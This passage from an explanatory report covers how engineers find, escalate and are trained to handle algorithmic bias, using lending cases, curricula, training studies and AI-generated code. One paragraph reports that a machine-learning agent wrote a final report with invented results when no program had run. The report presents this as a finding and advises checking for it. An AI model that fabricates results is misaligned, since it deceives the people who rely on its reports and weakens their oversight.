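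Participants said that regulators' examinations drove this work far more than lawsuits did. Examiners visit lenders routinely, even without a complaint, while the EEOC depends almost entirely on complaints from workers. A lawyer at one institution said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review". The examinations also limited the work. Firms tested credit models mainly for race and sex and showed little interest in other protected attributes, because regulators seemed satisfied with that. One engineer described a large gap between searching well enough to satisfy an examiner and searching for a better model. Another institution often skipped the statistical test for models based on ordinary credit data, confident that it could justify those models as common practice.

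The interviews left out small lenders and state regulators, and interviewees may have described their own employers favourably. The interviews also took place before the CFPB removed the effects test from its lending rule. Before removing it, the bureau had announced that it would not pursue bias on statistical evidence alone, which Black and colleagues say essentially ended its reviews of disparate impact. If examinations kept lenders doing this work, they will probably do less of it now, except where mortgage law or a state regulator still requires it.

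### Companies without examiners

Companies outside lending have fewer rules to follow, and fairness gets less attention there. For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 engineers at seven large technology companies who built recommender systems, which choose the posts, products or jobs that users see. All of them spent 10% or less of their time on fairness. Every company had a fairness team, but it usually got involved only once a model was running on real users, and it sometimes commented on an outdated design. Most of the engineers could choose whether to follow its advice. One said that his team would normally remove an input if asked, but that anything requiring a lot of work needed a wider discussion.

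The same engineers got on well with their legal teams, who were involved from the start and gave reasons. If the lawyers said no, one engineer explained, "then it is a clear 'no'". The engineers disliked vague advice that came too late to use, but they didn't resent being told what to do. The interviews date from 2022, and the companies may have reorganised since.

Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, found similar pressures among 26 practitioners from 23 countries. Fairness often came after model performance, deadlines and missing features. Ten of the 26 reported no official documentation of fairness requirements, and only four said managers or other leaders helped interpret them. One participant believed a Covid-19 model was fair if its accuracy exceeded 80%. The teams that de Souza Santos and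 colleagues studied were also short of time.

These studies sampled small numbers of people in different jobs, so their details are hard to compare. In all of them, though, product managers and engineers can usually set fairness advice aside, and the people doing the work want clearer instructions. Lenders differ mainly in having a required procedure that produces a written record. A lender that keeps a model with a disparate impact often has to document why.

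### A fairer model that costs half a point of accuracy

Suppose the lender in the loan example has trained the alternative model that relies more on rent payments than on postcode. The lender tests both models on 2,000 new applicants, 1,000 from each group, and gets these results.

| | Current model | Rent model |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in A and B | 560 and 440 | 540 and 470 |
| Impact ratio | 0.79 | 0.87 |
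| Repayers approved in A and B | 480 and 320 | 470 and 330 |
| Defaulters approved in A and B | 80 and 120 | 70 and 140 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 79.5% |
| Profit | €400,000 | €380,000 |

The engineer's first job is to find out whether the loss is real. Say the models disagree about 100 applicants in each group. Of those 200, the current model is right about 105 and the rent model about 95. The rent model's accuracy is therefore half a point lower, but the margin of error is

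$$1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{200}}{2000} = 1.4 \text{ percentage points}$$

The gap in selection rates shrinks from 12 points to 7, with a margin of error of about 3 points on that change. The evidence that the rent model is fairer on this measure is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is less accurate. But the loss in accuracy could still be nearly 2 points, and the best single estimate of its cost is €20,000, or 5% of the profit.

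The engineer should also work out who gains and who loses. Ten more creditworthy people in B get a loan, and ten fewer in A do. Twenty more people in B get a loan they will fail to repay.

It's best for the engineer to consult other people before the search starts. Loan officers know whether applicants can produce proof of rent. Model risk staff know how much lost performance the bank accepts elsewhere. Lawyers can advise on whether the law requires the change and how to describe its purpose without increasing legal risk.

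The bank should also talk to people who have been through its lending process, including some it refused and some who defaulted, because they may disagree about whether being refused a loan or defaulting on one is worse. A debt-advice charity could perhaps help with this. These people may also point out that anyone who lives with relatives, or pays a landlord in cash, has no rent record. The engineer can then check how the model treats such applicants. If the bank can't act on some of what it hears, it should tell the people it consulted and explain why.

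The manager who answers for the bank's lending, not the engineer, decides how much profit to give up, whether the current model is legally justified, and whether more loans in B justify more defaults there. The manager should take legal advice on these decisions. The engineer is responsible for getting the numbers right, presenting every serious option and making a recommendation. In this case, it might read: "The rent model approves 30 more people in B and 20 fewer in A. We estimate that it costs €20,000, but that difference could be due to chance. I recommend switching, provided that we watch defaults in B closely."

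The bank can base its written record on the memos that lenders prepare for regulators. According to Black and colleagues, these memos list the model's inputs, its performance and test results, any workable alternatives, and the reasons for not using them. The engineer should add the number of versions tried, the margins of error, whom the team consulted and what they said. The record should also name the person who decided and note any disagreement. If the bank had agreed before the test to accept a loss of up to one point of accuracy, the rent model would have qualified.

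Suppose the manager keeps the current model for now and asks for a larger test. With 8,000 applicants, the margin of error falls to 0.7 points. In the new test, the loss is 0.2 points and the gap narrows as before. The manager approves the switch, the record gets a second entry, and the monitoring engineer starts tracking early missed payments in B.

### Objecting, escalating and refusing

The manager could also have refused permanently. If the engineer presented the evidence fairly and received a written reason for the refusal, they have lost an argument about a decision that was someone else's to make. They could reasonably ask for a date to review the decision, or ask the compliance team why the bank tolerates larger losses elsewhere. Going to a newspaper over an honest disagreement involving €20,000 would be hard to defend.

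If the manager wants the engineer to delete the test, or to tell an examiner falsely that the search found no alternative, the engineer should refuse that specific request. "I won't sign this report without the second test" is easier to defend than a general objection to the project, and it makes it easier for the manager to back down. The engineer can also offer to write an accurate report instead.

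Such conflicts aren't rare. Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, surveyed 217 people who work in software. Of the 181 who answered the question, 68 (38%) said that their employer had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical. Among people who saw ethical problems in their employer's software, a quarter could rarely or never intervene. Of those who answered a question about raising concerns with senior colleagues, 27% said that doing so rarely or never changed the product, so most had seen it make some difference. The researchers recruited through a paid online panel and asked about all kinds of software, so these figures are only a rough guide to bias work.

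Escalation works best in a fixed order. The engineer writes first to their own manager, then to the person who owns the decision, then to compliance, legal or model-risk staff, and finally to the internal auditors or a confidential reporting line. The engineer skips anyone who is part of the problem. Each message should contain the same short statement of the facts, the engineer's request and the date by which they need an answer. If the system is already harming people, the engineer should ask for a pause at once, even if the dispute is unresolved.

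Pappas and Berne recommend rehearsing the conversation, because junior staff often know what they ought to say but not how to say it safely. A colleague can play the manager and give the likely replies, such as that every competitor does the same or that the lawyers haven't complained. The fair lending staff had found their own methods, and one of them would ask colleagues, "would you really want your grandmother to know that we were doing this?" These staff had a law and a regulator behind them and still resorted to such appeals, which suggests that much depends on goodwill.

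### Protection for people who speak up

The ACM's code says that when leaders do not act on a risk of harm, it may be necessary to blow the whistle. It also warns that careless reporting can do harm. But a professional society can't protect anyone's job, and the law protects it only in part.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, argue that ordinary US whistleblower law protects people who report violations of the law, which is little help when a danger is still legal. This is a problem for engineers who report bias, because it is often disputed whether a gap between groups is unlawful. Title VII does protect employees who oppose a practice that they reasonably believe it forbids. An engineer who reports a gap in a car-loan model is less secure now that the federal lending rule no longer covers disparate impact, although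 courts have consistently read the underlying statute as covering it. When a government narrows a rule against discrimination, it may also narrow the protection for people who report breaches.

Contracts can also stop people from raising concerns. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns.

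Retaliation is hard to prove, even where the law forbids it. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company cited sex discrimination against a male colleague and said her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal. She denies the accusation. An outsider can't tell who is right, and colleagues deciding whether to speak up will judge for themselves whether she was punished for objecting.

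One of several proposals before Congress would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies that the Federal Trade Commission oversees. Three House members from both parties introduced the bill on 9 October 2026, according to the Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). The commission has given up disparate-impact claims, so the law would probably do more for an engineer whose employer lied to customers about its bias tests than for one who had only found a gap in outcomes between groups.

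In the European Union, the AI Act extends the protections of the 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. But the Act's duties on bias in stand-alone high-risk systems don't start until December 2027, so until then an engineer may have no breach of those duties to report.

Anyone who is thinking of reporting a problem outside the company should first get advice from a lawyer who doesn't work for it. They should keep dated notes of what they reported and to whom. They should leave applicants' files where they are, because copying personal data could break the law and give the employer a legitimate reason to dismiss them.

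### Whose responsibility it is

Some critics think it is a mistake to make engineers answer for bias at all. Their first complaint is that the power lies with executives, who choose the product, the budget and the deadline, and with lawmakers, who decide what a company has to justify. A course on bias is cheap by comparison, and when a system turns out to be unfair, the company can point to its trained engineers. The nine practitioners interviewed for *Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025) mostly wanted help from people with more authority. They stressed that technical corrections alone can't ensure fairness, and many saw regulation as a safeguard because without it their good intentions weakened under deadlines and unclear policies.

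The second complaint is that technical work disguises political questions. One such question about who gets what is how much profit a bank should give up so that more people in group B get loans. An engineer who types a tolerance of 5 points into a settings file answers it for the bank, without any debate by borrowers or members of parliament. Adjusting the model also doesn't address why only 40% of B's applicants would repay. The cause may be low wages or high rents, which no lender's engineer can change.

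The usual reply is that nobody else can see the choices in the code. A manager can't choose the rent model if no one has trained it. A lawmaker who reads that a bank "searched for alternatives" won't know that it only deleted inputs one at a time. The engineer does know, and so has a duty to look for better options and describe them honestly. This is a good argument for teaching engineers about bias, but it doesn't give them the right to settle the political question, or give managers an excuse to leave it to them.

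The fair lending interviews give each side some support. Participants said the testing happened because examiners were coming, and training can't replace that pressure. Yet examiners could judge a search only from what the lender's staff had done and written down. The interviews also expose a weakness in the reply, because at lenders that hide test results from modellers, training the modellers would achieve little until they could see the results. They understand the code but don't know about the gap, which is visible only to people who can't easily change the code.

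A company that is serious about sharing the responsibility will give its engineers time for the work, access to the results and a named manager who must answer them in writing. Most of the engineers in Yan and colleagues' study thought more time for fairness work could help, but they were neutral about whether they got it.

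## What engineers are taught and how they are assessed

An engineer who doesn't know how to test a system gains little from having time, access to results and a manager who answers in writing. Professional societies, accreditors and lawmakers have all set out what people who work with AI should learn, but few of their documents go into detail about finding and reducing bias.

### Curricula and accreditation

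The most specific guidance is *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (CS2023), by ACM, IEEE-CS and AAAI (2023), three professional societies that publish recommendations for computer science degrees about once a decade. In its summary, ACM (2024) distinguishes the topics every graduate must know from those for students who study an area in depth.

ACM (2023) recommends 12 hours of teaching on AI for all students, including four on machine learning and three on AI's applications and effects on society. Students who specialise get six more hours on machine learning and three more on society. Ethics also has its own area of the curriculum, and each of the other 16 areas includes a unit on it, according to *Strategies for Operationalizing the CS2023 Society-Ethics-Profession Recommendations* (2024). The topics in ACM's *SEP CS Core*, a working page for the ethics area, include ways to recognise and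 report designs that may break the law or a professional code. But the three hours all students get on AI's applications and effects must cover far more than bias, and a student could easily graduate without measuring how a system's results differ between groups.

Universities can ignore CS2023, but a degree accredited by ABET, the main US accreditor of engineering and computing programmes, must meet ABET's criteria to stay accredited. *Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs* (ABET, 2025), which covers reviews in 2026–27, requires graduates to be able to recognise ethical responsibilities, make informed judgements that consider the effects on society, and draw conclusions from data. Its general criteria for bachelor's degrees mention neither AI nor bias. Each university chooses its own evidence of ethical judgement, so an essay about a bridge collapse could count as much as an exercise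 in testing a hiring model for bias.

ABET has also dropped the word "inclusive" from its teamwork requirement. NC State's *Student Outcomes* (2022) gives the earlier wording, which required students to learn to create a "collaborative and inclusive environment" in their teams. The change affects what ABET expects of teamwork more than what students learn about bias in products.

According to CSAB, which helps ABET set its criteria for computing degrees, ABET's computing commission proposed in July 2026 to add the responsible use of AI to the curriculum and to define "professional responsibilities", with a final decision due in autumn 2027. "Responsible use" could mean testing a model for bias, or only that students shouldn't hand in a chatbot's work as their own. CSAB also reports that ABET proposed its first criteria for degrees in AI and machine learning in October 2025, with final action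 due in autumn 2026.

### Specialists and everyone else

A European standard, BSI's *EN 18274:2026* (2026), sets out the knowledge, skills and attitudes that a professional AI ethicist needs. The September 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025), lists 11 competences. Five concern governance, including communication and telling ethical concerns from legal ones. The other six concern the life of an AI system, including impact assessment, ethics-based auditing and mediation. None of the 11 headings mentions data or statistics, although an auditor needs both to find a gap between groups, so a company that hires an ethicist will probably still need an engineer who can run the tests.

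For everyone else who works with AI, the European Union weakened the AI Act's literacy duty in July 2026. Article 4 used to require companies that make or use AI systems to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Companies must now "take measures to support" this understanding, considering what their staff already know and whom the systems affect, but they needn't guarantee any particular level. The legislators argued that a strict duty didn't suit every company and burdened small ones. A short online course might now be enough, even if it left staff unable to calculate an impact ratio. Article 10 will give companies a stronger reason to train engineers, because a provider that must examine its data for bias needs someone who can do it.

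Experts have found it hard to decide who needs which skills. Naiseh, Bentley and Ramchurn (2022), in *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS)*, report on a UK workshop held in September 2021 about the skills needed to build trustworthy autonomous systems, such as robots and self-driving cars. Forty experts attended the talks, but only 14 stayed to draw up the list of skills, which worried the organisers. The technical skills on the list include bias detection and mitigation, ethical decision-making, programming and hardware design. The experts considered all of these necessary in every role, though Naiseh and colleagues add that roles will need them at different levels. The list doesn't give those levels, so it is little help to someone planning a course.

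A more practical approach would be to teach every engineer enough to notice a possible problem and know when to ask for help. They should be able to question what a label measures, read a table of results by group, recognise a sample that is too small, and keep a record of what they did. Specialists also need to be able to choose between fairness measures, estimate group membership, correct for many comparisons, and change a model without moving the harm to someone else. What every engineer should learn, and what can be left to specialists, depends on the product. An engineer who writes braking software needs to know how far away the car detects a wheelchair user, but not how to estimate race from a surname.

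### Ways of teaching

Georgia Tech (2024) teaches the subject in a separate course on AI and ethics. In one module, students use software tools to measure bias and then turn a biased dataset into "a more objective solution". They practise measuring and correcting bias on the same data, but they know from the start that the dataset is biased. Engineers at work usually have to find that out for themselves.

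Another course, described in Estrada (2023), assumes no background in computer science and ends with a project in which students informally audit a specific AI application from the outside. Students learn to research how a real product works and whom it affects. But because outsiders can rarely see a product's training data or change its model, students get little practice in tracing the cause of a gap or fixing it.

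*A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest recent study of such courses. It covers 24 syllabuses from 16 US institutions, 18 for graduate courses and six for undergraduate ones. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, scored each syllabus on 20 criteria from the viewpoints of an instructor, a department chair, an internal reviewer and an external reviewer. The syllabuses regularly mentioned bias mitigation, but their goals were often unclear. Graduate courses scored higher on most criteria, and 55% of them covered fairness, compared with 33% of undergraduate courses. The courses had little reading in common, and the most popular book appeared in only four of them.

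These results are a rough guide at best. The four reviewers were one model with four sets of instructions, so their disagreements show little about how real department chairs and instructors differ. When Andrews and colleagues asked the model for overall trends, it counted more syllabuses than they had given it, and they had to check its counts by hand. A syllabus also doesn't show how well anyone teaches a topic. The finding about unclear goals is still useful, because no exam can test a goal like "understand algorithmic bias", but one can easily test whether students can find which of ten jobs has a gap and say how sure they are.

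Universities can instead put ethics inside technical courses. In Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme, philosophers help design and teach short modules within computer science courses, so students meet an ethical question alongside the technique that raises it. Model AI Assignments, a collection of shared teaching materials, has a set made for CS2023's three hours on AI and society. The set includes slides on bias in datasets, algorithms and evaluation, and two worksheets that take students six to nine hours to complete independently. A module like this reaches students who wouldn't choose an ethics course. But students who work alone don't have to persuade anyone, and by the next term they can easily forget a topic covered in three hours of lectures.

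Role play can supply the missing argument. An instructor could use the lender's choice between its current model and the rent model. One student would play the engineer, another a manager with a profit target, and a third an applicant who pays rent in cash and so has no record of it. Halfway through, the manager asks the engineer to leave a failed test out of the report. The exercise lets students practice what to say, as Pappas and Berne recommend for junior staff. It can't reproduce the fear of losing a job, and a confident speaker may do well with the wrong numbers.

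Training at work can use the company's own systems. For example, a bank could give its engineers last quarter's decisions on car loans and a day to report any gap, its likely cause and what they would do next. Engineers will probably remember a problem in their own product longer than one in a public dataset. However, the employer picks the exercise and may avoid a system whose faults would be expensive to fix. Lenders that hide test results from the people who build models would also have to change who may see the data.

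These methods work best together. The experts at the UK workshop suggested that students from different disciplines collaborate on assessed projects, which would put a law student's objections and an engineer's calculations in the same report.

### Tasks that show competence

Each competence in this table has a task that an instructor or employer could set.

| Competence | Who needs it | Task | Sign of failure |
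|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning a label | Everyone | Explain whom a hospital would miss if it chose patients by predicted cost | Reports that the model predicts cost accurately and stops there |
| Judging a small sample | Everyone | Interpret a test that found no significant gap in a group of 30 | Concludes that the system is fair |
| Raising a concern | Everyone | Write half a page to a manager who wants to leave out a failed test | Expresses general worry but makes no request |
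| Finding a gap hidden by pooled data | Specialist | Analyse applications for several jobs whose overall impact ratio is above 0.8 | Reports only the overall ratio |
| Defending a measure | Specialist | Explain to a refused applicant in group B why the lender compares true positive rates when it approves fewer people from B | Recites the formula, or says that the software chose it |
| Testing a language model | Specialist | Design a paired test for an employer's CV screener | Uses a short prompt and one name for each group |
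| Correcting a gap | Specialist | Narrow a gap and list who gains and who loses | Closes it by refusing more people in group A and calls that a success |
| Monitoring | Specialist | Set an alert for 50 applicants a week from each group and estimate its false alarms | Sets an alert that goes off every month by chance |
| Checking an AI agent's work | Anyone who uses one | Find two planted errors in an agent's bias report | Accepts the report because the code runs |

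Some of the datasets should contain no real gap. If every exercise contains a bias, students learn to keep searching until they find something, and will do the same at work. An examiner can give half the class a file with a real gap and the other half a file in which chance alone produced a few low ratios, then give equal credit for a correct report on either file.

Students need to defend a measure in a live conversation, preferably with someone from outside the course who has been refused a loan or a job. The examiner shouldn't expect the student to convince the applicant. To answer well, the student should admit what the measure ignores and explain what the applicant can do if the data about them are wrong.

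### What quizzes and certificates show

A quiz can easily check whether engineers know what a false positive is and can calculate an impact ratio. Those who can't aren't ready for harder tasks, so a quiz is a sensible first step. But engineers taking a quiz know from the question that there is something to find, while at work they have to notice for themselves that a label is suspicious or that the overall figure combines data from two jobs.

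Take-home quizzes are also a weaker measure of what students know now that AI systems can answer them. An instructor can ask students to explain their answers in person, or allow AI and set a task where the hard part is deciding what to ask it.

The value of a certificate depends on what the holder had to do to earn it. Some certificates require only attendance, while others require a supervised exam or a review of real work. An employer should ask to see the assessed task and the marking scheme. They should also check the date, because a course from 2023 would have taught little about testing agents. EN 18274 may make certificates for AI ethicists easier to compare, since examiners could all work from the same list. Even then, a certificate describes the holder only on the day of the exam and is no evidence that the systems they build are fair.

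### Bias in code that AI writes

AI coding agents, which write programs, run them and fix errors, now produce much of the code that engineers used to write by hand, and that code can discriminate. Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, gave four language models 343 programming tasks, such as writing a function that decides whether someone is suited to journalism. They then tested each function on pairs of invented people. One function accepted journalism graduates unless they were transgender. Depending on the model, 28% to 61% of the working programs gave different results when only a sensitive attribute changed.

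The models tested are old, and GPT-3.5 did worst. The attributes included education and employment status, which can be good reasons for a decision in some tasks. The range was 4% to 19% for race alone and 5% to 21% for gender. The testing method will stay useful longer than the results, because engineers can use it on code from any model.

Asking a model to reason before it writes code has had mixed effects on bias. When Rabbi and colleagues told models to think step by step and consider fairness, GPT-3.5's bias rate rose from 61% to 73%, one other model got worse, and two barely changed. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models with prompts that didn't mention fairness, and found that reasoning lowered the average bias rate from 64% to 40%. But the code scored lower after reasoning on an automatic check of errors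 and coding style, 0.59 instead of 0.72. Some models reasoned without bias and then wrote biased code, so reading the reasoning can't replace testing the program.

A separate reviewer worked better than general instructions. Rabbi and colleagues set up teams of GPT-3.5 agents in roles such as designer, developer and tester. Telling every agent to be fair produced more bias than telling none of them. In another set-up, one agent first listed the attributes the task needed and ruled out all the others. A second agent checked the code against the list, and a third rewrote the code where necessary. This reduced bias by 65% compared with a developer agent alone, and the code used the right attributes more often. However, the method depends on that first list, and it can't catch a proxy such as postcode if the task description asks for postcodes.

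Bias can be harder to see in code that trains a model than in a simple rule. In *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models to write programs that predict outcomes such as creditworthiness, and gave them a list of attributes they could use. The models used a given sensitive attribute about 59% of the time when they wrote explicit rules, and about 88% of the time when they wrote code to train a machine-learning model. They were selective about which attributes they used. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, kept 89% of the sensitive attributes but only 11% of irrelevant ones such as favourite colour.

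Bui and colleagues count any use of a sensitive attribute as bias, which is too strict, because including one doesn't always make a model unfair. But a US lender that trains a model on race faces a serious legal risk, and an engineer who only checks that the program runs won't notice it. Giving the language model a general instruction to avoid bias didn't help. Explicitly forbidding sensitive attributes worked better, especially when the language model also had to think step by step, but some bias remained.

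### Using agents to test for bias

Agents can already do much of the calculation in a bias test. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested two agents on reproducing results from 54 papers. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93% to 94% of the tasks right in each of three runs, and repaired broken code without help. OpenAI's Codex got 58% to 65%. Both recognised all ten tasks that lacked sufficient data or code. Comparing selection rates across 700 jobs is similar work, and an agent can do it much faster than a person.

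Agents have done worse when they had to decide what fairness required. Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026), in *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, asked two agents to build a skin cancer detector from more than 17,000 images labelled by skin tone. They ran each agent seven times with each of four instructions. When AIDE, the better agent, was told only to be fair towards skin tone, none of its seven programs read the skin-tone column. When the instruction named a fairness measure, three of the seven programs checked that measure and tried to improve it. When the instruction also suggested methods, all seven did.

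None of this made the detectors fairer. Many of AIDE's programs gave more weight to underrepresented skin tones, but for the darkest skin the detector was often little better than guessing, and extra weight couldn't fix that. Detectors designed by experts were more accurate and fairer. In some early runs, a software fault prevented any program from running, but AIDE still wrote a final report with invented results. The study covered one task and used models of the GPT-4.1 generation, so newer agents may well do better. Invented results are still worth checking for with any agent, because they look the same as real ones.

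Engineers therefore need to write less code and to specify and check more. The lender's engineers would do better to give the agent the written test plan and name the file it may not use until the final test than to tell it to "check this model for bias." *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a standard record for tests of language models, with an identifier, the steps for producing prompts and for collecting and scoring answers, and the resulting level of fairness. A colleague can use such a record to repeat an agent's test without relying on the agent's summary.

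The engineer should also check what data the agent tested on. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* found that earlier studies had tested language models on data with equal numbers of people from each group and with each outcome. This made the models look 36% to 138% fairer than they did on realistic data. An agent might balance a test file the same way because that is common in published code.

To check the whole process, the engineer can widen the gap between groups by a known amount in a copy of the file. Changing 50 of the lender's 440 approvals in group B to refusals should lower B's selection rate from 44% to 39% and the impact ratio from 0.79 to 0.70. If the agent's report doesn't show this, its test is wrong or never ran. The engineer can then recalculate one or two figures by hand from the saved decisions.

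An agent can also list the arguments for each measure of fairness or draft the explanation to a refused applicant. But the lender still has to decide which differences between applicants are good reasons to refuse a loan, and one of its employees has to answer when the applicant objects.

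## Whether training changes what engineers build

Suppose the lender in the loan example sends its engineers on a two-day course about bias. Afterwards it could ask whether they liked the course, test what they know, ask what they intend to do, watch them work on a practice file, or measure bias in the next model they release. These measures run from the weakest evidence to the strongest, because an engineer can enjoy a course without learning much, or learn a great deal and change nothing at work. But a satisfaction form takes five minutes, while measuring bias in a finished system takes months, and the result also depends on data, managers and deadlines. Most evaluations therefore use only the first three measures.

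### What evaluations of ethics teaching measure

*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how computer science departments evaluate their ethics teaching. Most rely on students' reports of satisfaction and awareness. At Harvard, for example, 85% of students agreed that an ethics lecture had made them more interested in the moral issues it covered. Only a few studies have observed students applying what they learned.

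In a 2022 University of Toronto study, 217 students had two ethics modules inside a programming course and 624 did not, according to Somerset's *Notes on 'Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses'*. The modules were associated with more interest in ethical issues and more confidence in dealing with them. But the researchers did not assign students at random, and the two groups differed in their demographics.

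A follow-up in 2023 found that several modules in one term raised confidence no more than a single module did. Confidence scores fell between terms and recovered after the next module, so short refreshers may be a better use of time than one long course, at least for confidence. The Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations* also describes a 2024 study of students who had been on work placements. The results suggest that the modules helped them recognise and handle ethical issues at work. This is closer to measuring behaviour than the confidence scores are, but students can't report problems they didn't notice.

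*The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022) reports positive results from modules at Northeastern University, but says that use of such modules has grown faster than the evidence that they work. Farghally, Seyam and Ellis (2025) studied ethics teaching in three courses and again measured students' confidence and opinions.

Confidence in acting on ethical concerns may even go with mistaken beliefs about technology. For *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025), Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues surveyed 464 computing students and professionals in the United States. Those who had taken a course in ethics or professionalism were more confident that they could act on ethical concerns (a standardised coefficient of 0.30, where 0 means no relationship). They also agreed more with a group of statements that overrate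 technology (0.17). These included claims that the right techniques can always correct biases in a dataset and that a large enough dataset can overcome any bias in how people collected it. An engineer who believes either claim is likely to keep a bad label, such as arrests used to measure crime, even though more arrest records don't reveal who committed the crimes that police missed. The survey can't show that the courses caused these beliefs, because people who already held them may have been more likely to take a course.

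Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 students and recent graduates about a real decision, their search for a job. All were from universities that taught AI ethics in some form. Respondents ranked six considerations and put pay first, with an average rank of 2.31, and ethical concerns last, at 5.01. There was no group without ethics teaching, so the survey doesn't show whether the teaching had any effect. Its questions about specific concerns covered military work, privacy, working conditions, the environment and mental health, but not discrimination.

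Of the final-year students and recent graduates, 22% were strongly concerned about working for a company that invades people's privacy, but only 1% thought the field as a whole shared that concern. People who think they are alone in worrying have a reason to keep quiet. An instructor could correct that impression in ten minutes by showing a class its own anonymous answers.

There is better evidence on behaviour from a related kind of training. *The Mixed Effects of Online Diversity Training* (2018) describes a large field experiment in which an international organisation gave staff a short online course. Attitudes changed, but the researchers found only limited change in behaviour. The course was not about engineering, but the result is a reason not to assume that people whose attitudes change will also act differently.

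### The field experiment on 400 engineers

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) is the strongest study of finished algorithms. The researchers had about 400 machine learning engineers each build an algorithm to predict people's maths ability from the kind of information on a job application. Each algorithm then made predictions for 20,000 people who were not in the training data, for a total of 8.2 million predictions. These people had taken a standard maths test in a survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, so the researchers could compare every prediction with a real score. They also ran a paired test on candidates' gender.

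The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. Most of the engineers received training data that over-represented people who fitted the stereotype about who is good at maths, so the data gave a misleading picture of women.

| Training data | Extra help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | None | The comparison group |
| Representative | None | Less biased predictions, and more hours of work |
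| Flawed | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate predictions, mainly because errors varied less |
| Flawed | The reminder and a short paper on correcting unrepresentative samples | Less bias from engineers who understood the paper, but most did not follow it |

Better data did the most to reduce bias. About a third of its benefit came through the engineers, who worked longer and responded more strongly to rewards when they had good data. The researchers also varied the rewards at random, which for students meant changing the accuracy needed to pass the assignment and the extra credit for doing better. They argue that good data gives engineers more reason to work longer because each extra hour achieves more. Klein (2020), in *Seeking More Objective AI Algorithms*, reports that Cowgill made the same point in a talk, saying that data, effort and incentives reinforce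 one another.

The result for the reminder is easy to misread, because a model can become more accurate without becoming less biased. For any group of people,

$$\text{mean squared error} = (\text{average error})^2 + \text{variance of the errors}$$

Suppose an algorithm predicts women's scores 15 points too low on average, and the errors have a standard deviation of 20 points. The mean squared error is 225 + 400, or 625. If a reminder makes the engineer more careful and the standard deviation falls to 12, the mean squared error falls by 41%, to 369. The predictions for women are still 15 points too low on average, but a company that measured only accuracy would conclude that the reminder had fixed the problem.

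Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most engineers given it didn't follow its advice, and this group's algorithms ended up worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. In their registered plan for *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) had anticipated that engineers might not understand the guidance, or might ignore or misapply it. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) reports the same difficulty, citing a survey by Evans and Maris in which respondents had particular trouble turning ethics requirements into design measures.

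The researchers chose at random who received the paper, but not who understood it, so the experiment doesn't show that understanding the guidance makes engineers' code less biased. Those who understood it may have been better engineers, who would have done well with a reminder alone. The paper was also a short document that arrived with a homework assignment. A course with practice and feedback might do better, but the experiment did not test one.

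### Who writes the code

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, minority engineers or people with low scores on the Implicit Association Test wrote less biased code. The test measured how strongly people associated gender with careers. The result is weak for Black and Latino engineers, who made up only about 5% of the engineers, or roughly 20 people. It is stronger for women, who made up 29%.

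Averaging a man's and a woman's algorithms reduced error more than averaging two men's, because two men's prediction errors tended to be similar. For example, if each algorithm's errors have a standard deviation of 20 points and the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces the standard deviation to 19 points. If the correlation is 0.4, averaging reduces it to 16.7 points. But if both algorithms predict women's scores 15 points too low, their average will also be 15 points too low.

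The engineers worked separately, and the researchers combined their predictions afterwards, so the experiment didn't test whether a mixed team would notice more problems while discussing a design. The results do suggest that hiring a few women without changing the data is a poor way to remove bias and unfair to the women, who would be held responsible for a problem in the data.

### How far the result reaches

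About 80% of the engineers were in a university machine learning bootcamp. They had 1.2 years of work experience on average, though 31% had already worked as software engineers at a well-known company. The rest were freelancers with nearly four years of experience. The researchers planned to recruit 200 freelancers but recruited only 60. All the engineers did the same task, with one kind of flaw in the data. The published four-page summary gives the direction of the effects but not their size, so a manager can't use it to work out how much bias a better dataset would remove for a given cost.

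The grading also made the task easier than real work in one respect. The researchers scored every algorithm on a representative group of people, so correcting for the flawed sample improved an engineer's score. At many companies, engineers test a model on records from the same source as the training data. If those records leave out the same people, an engineer who corrects for the gap can appear to have built a less accurate model than one who doesn't.

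The experiment took place in 2019, before AI agents wrote much of the code. An engineer today might paste the technical paper into an agent's instructions without needing to understand it. But the agents Richter and colleagues tested applied corrections like those in the paper and still built detectors that worked badly for the darkest skin.

### Notifications and toolkits

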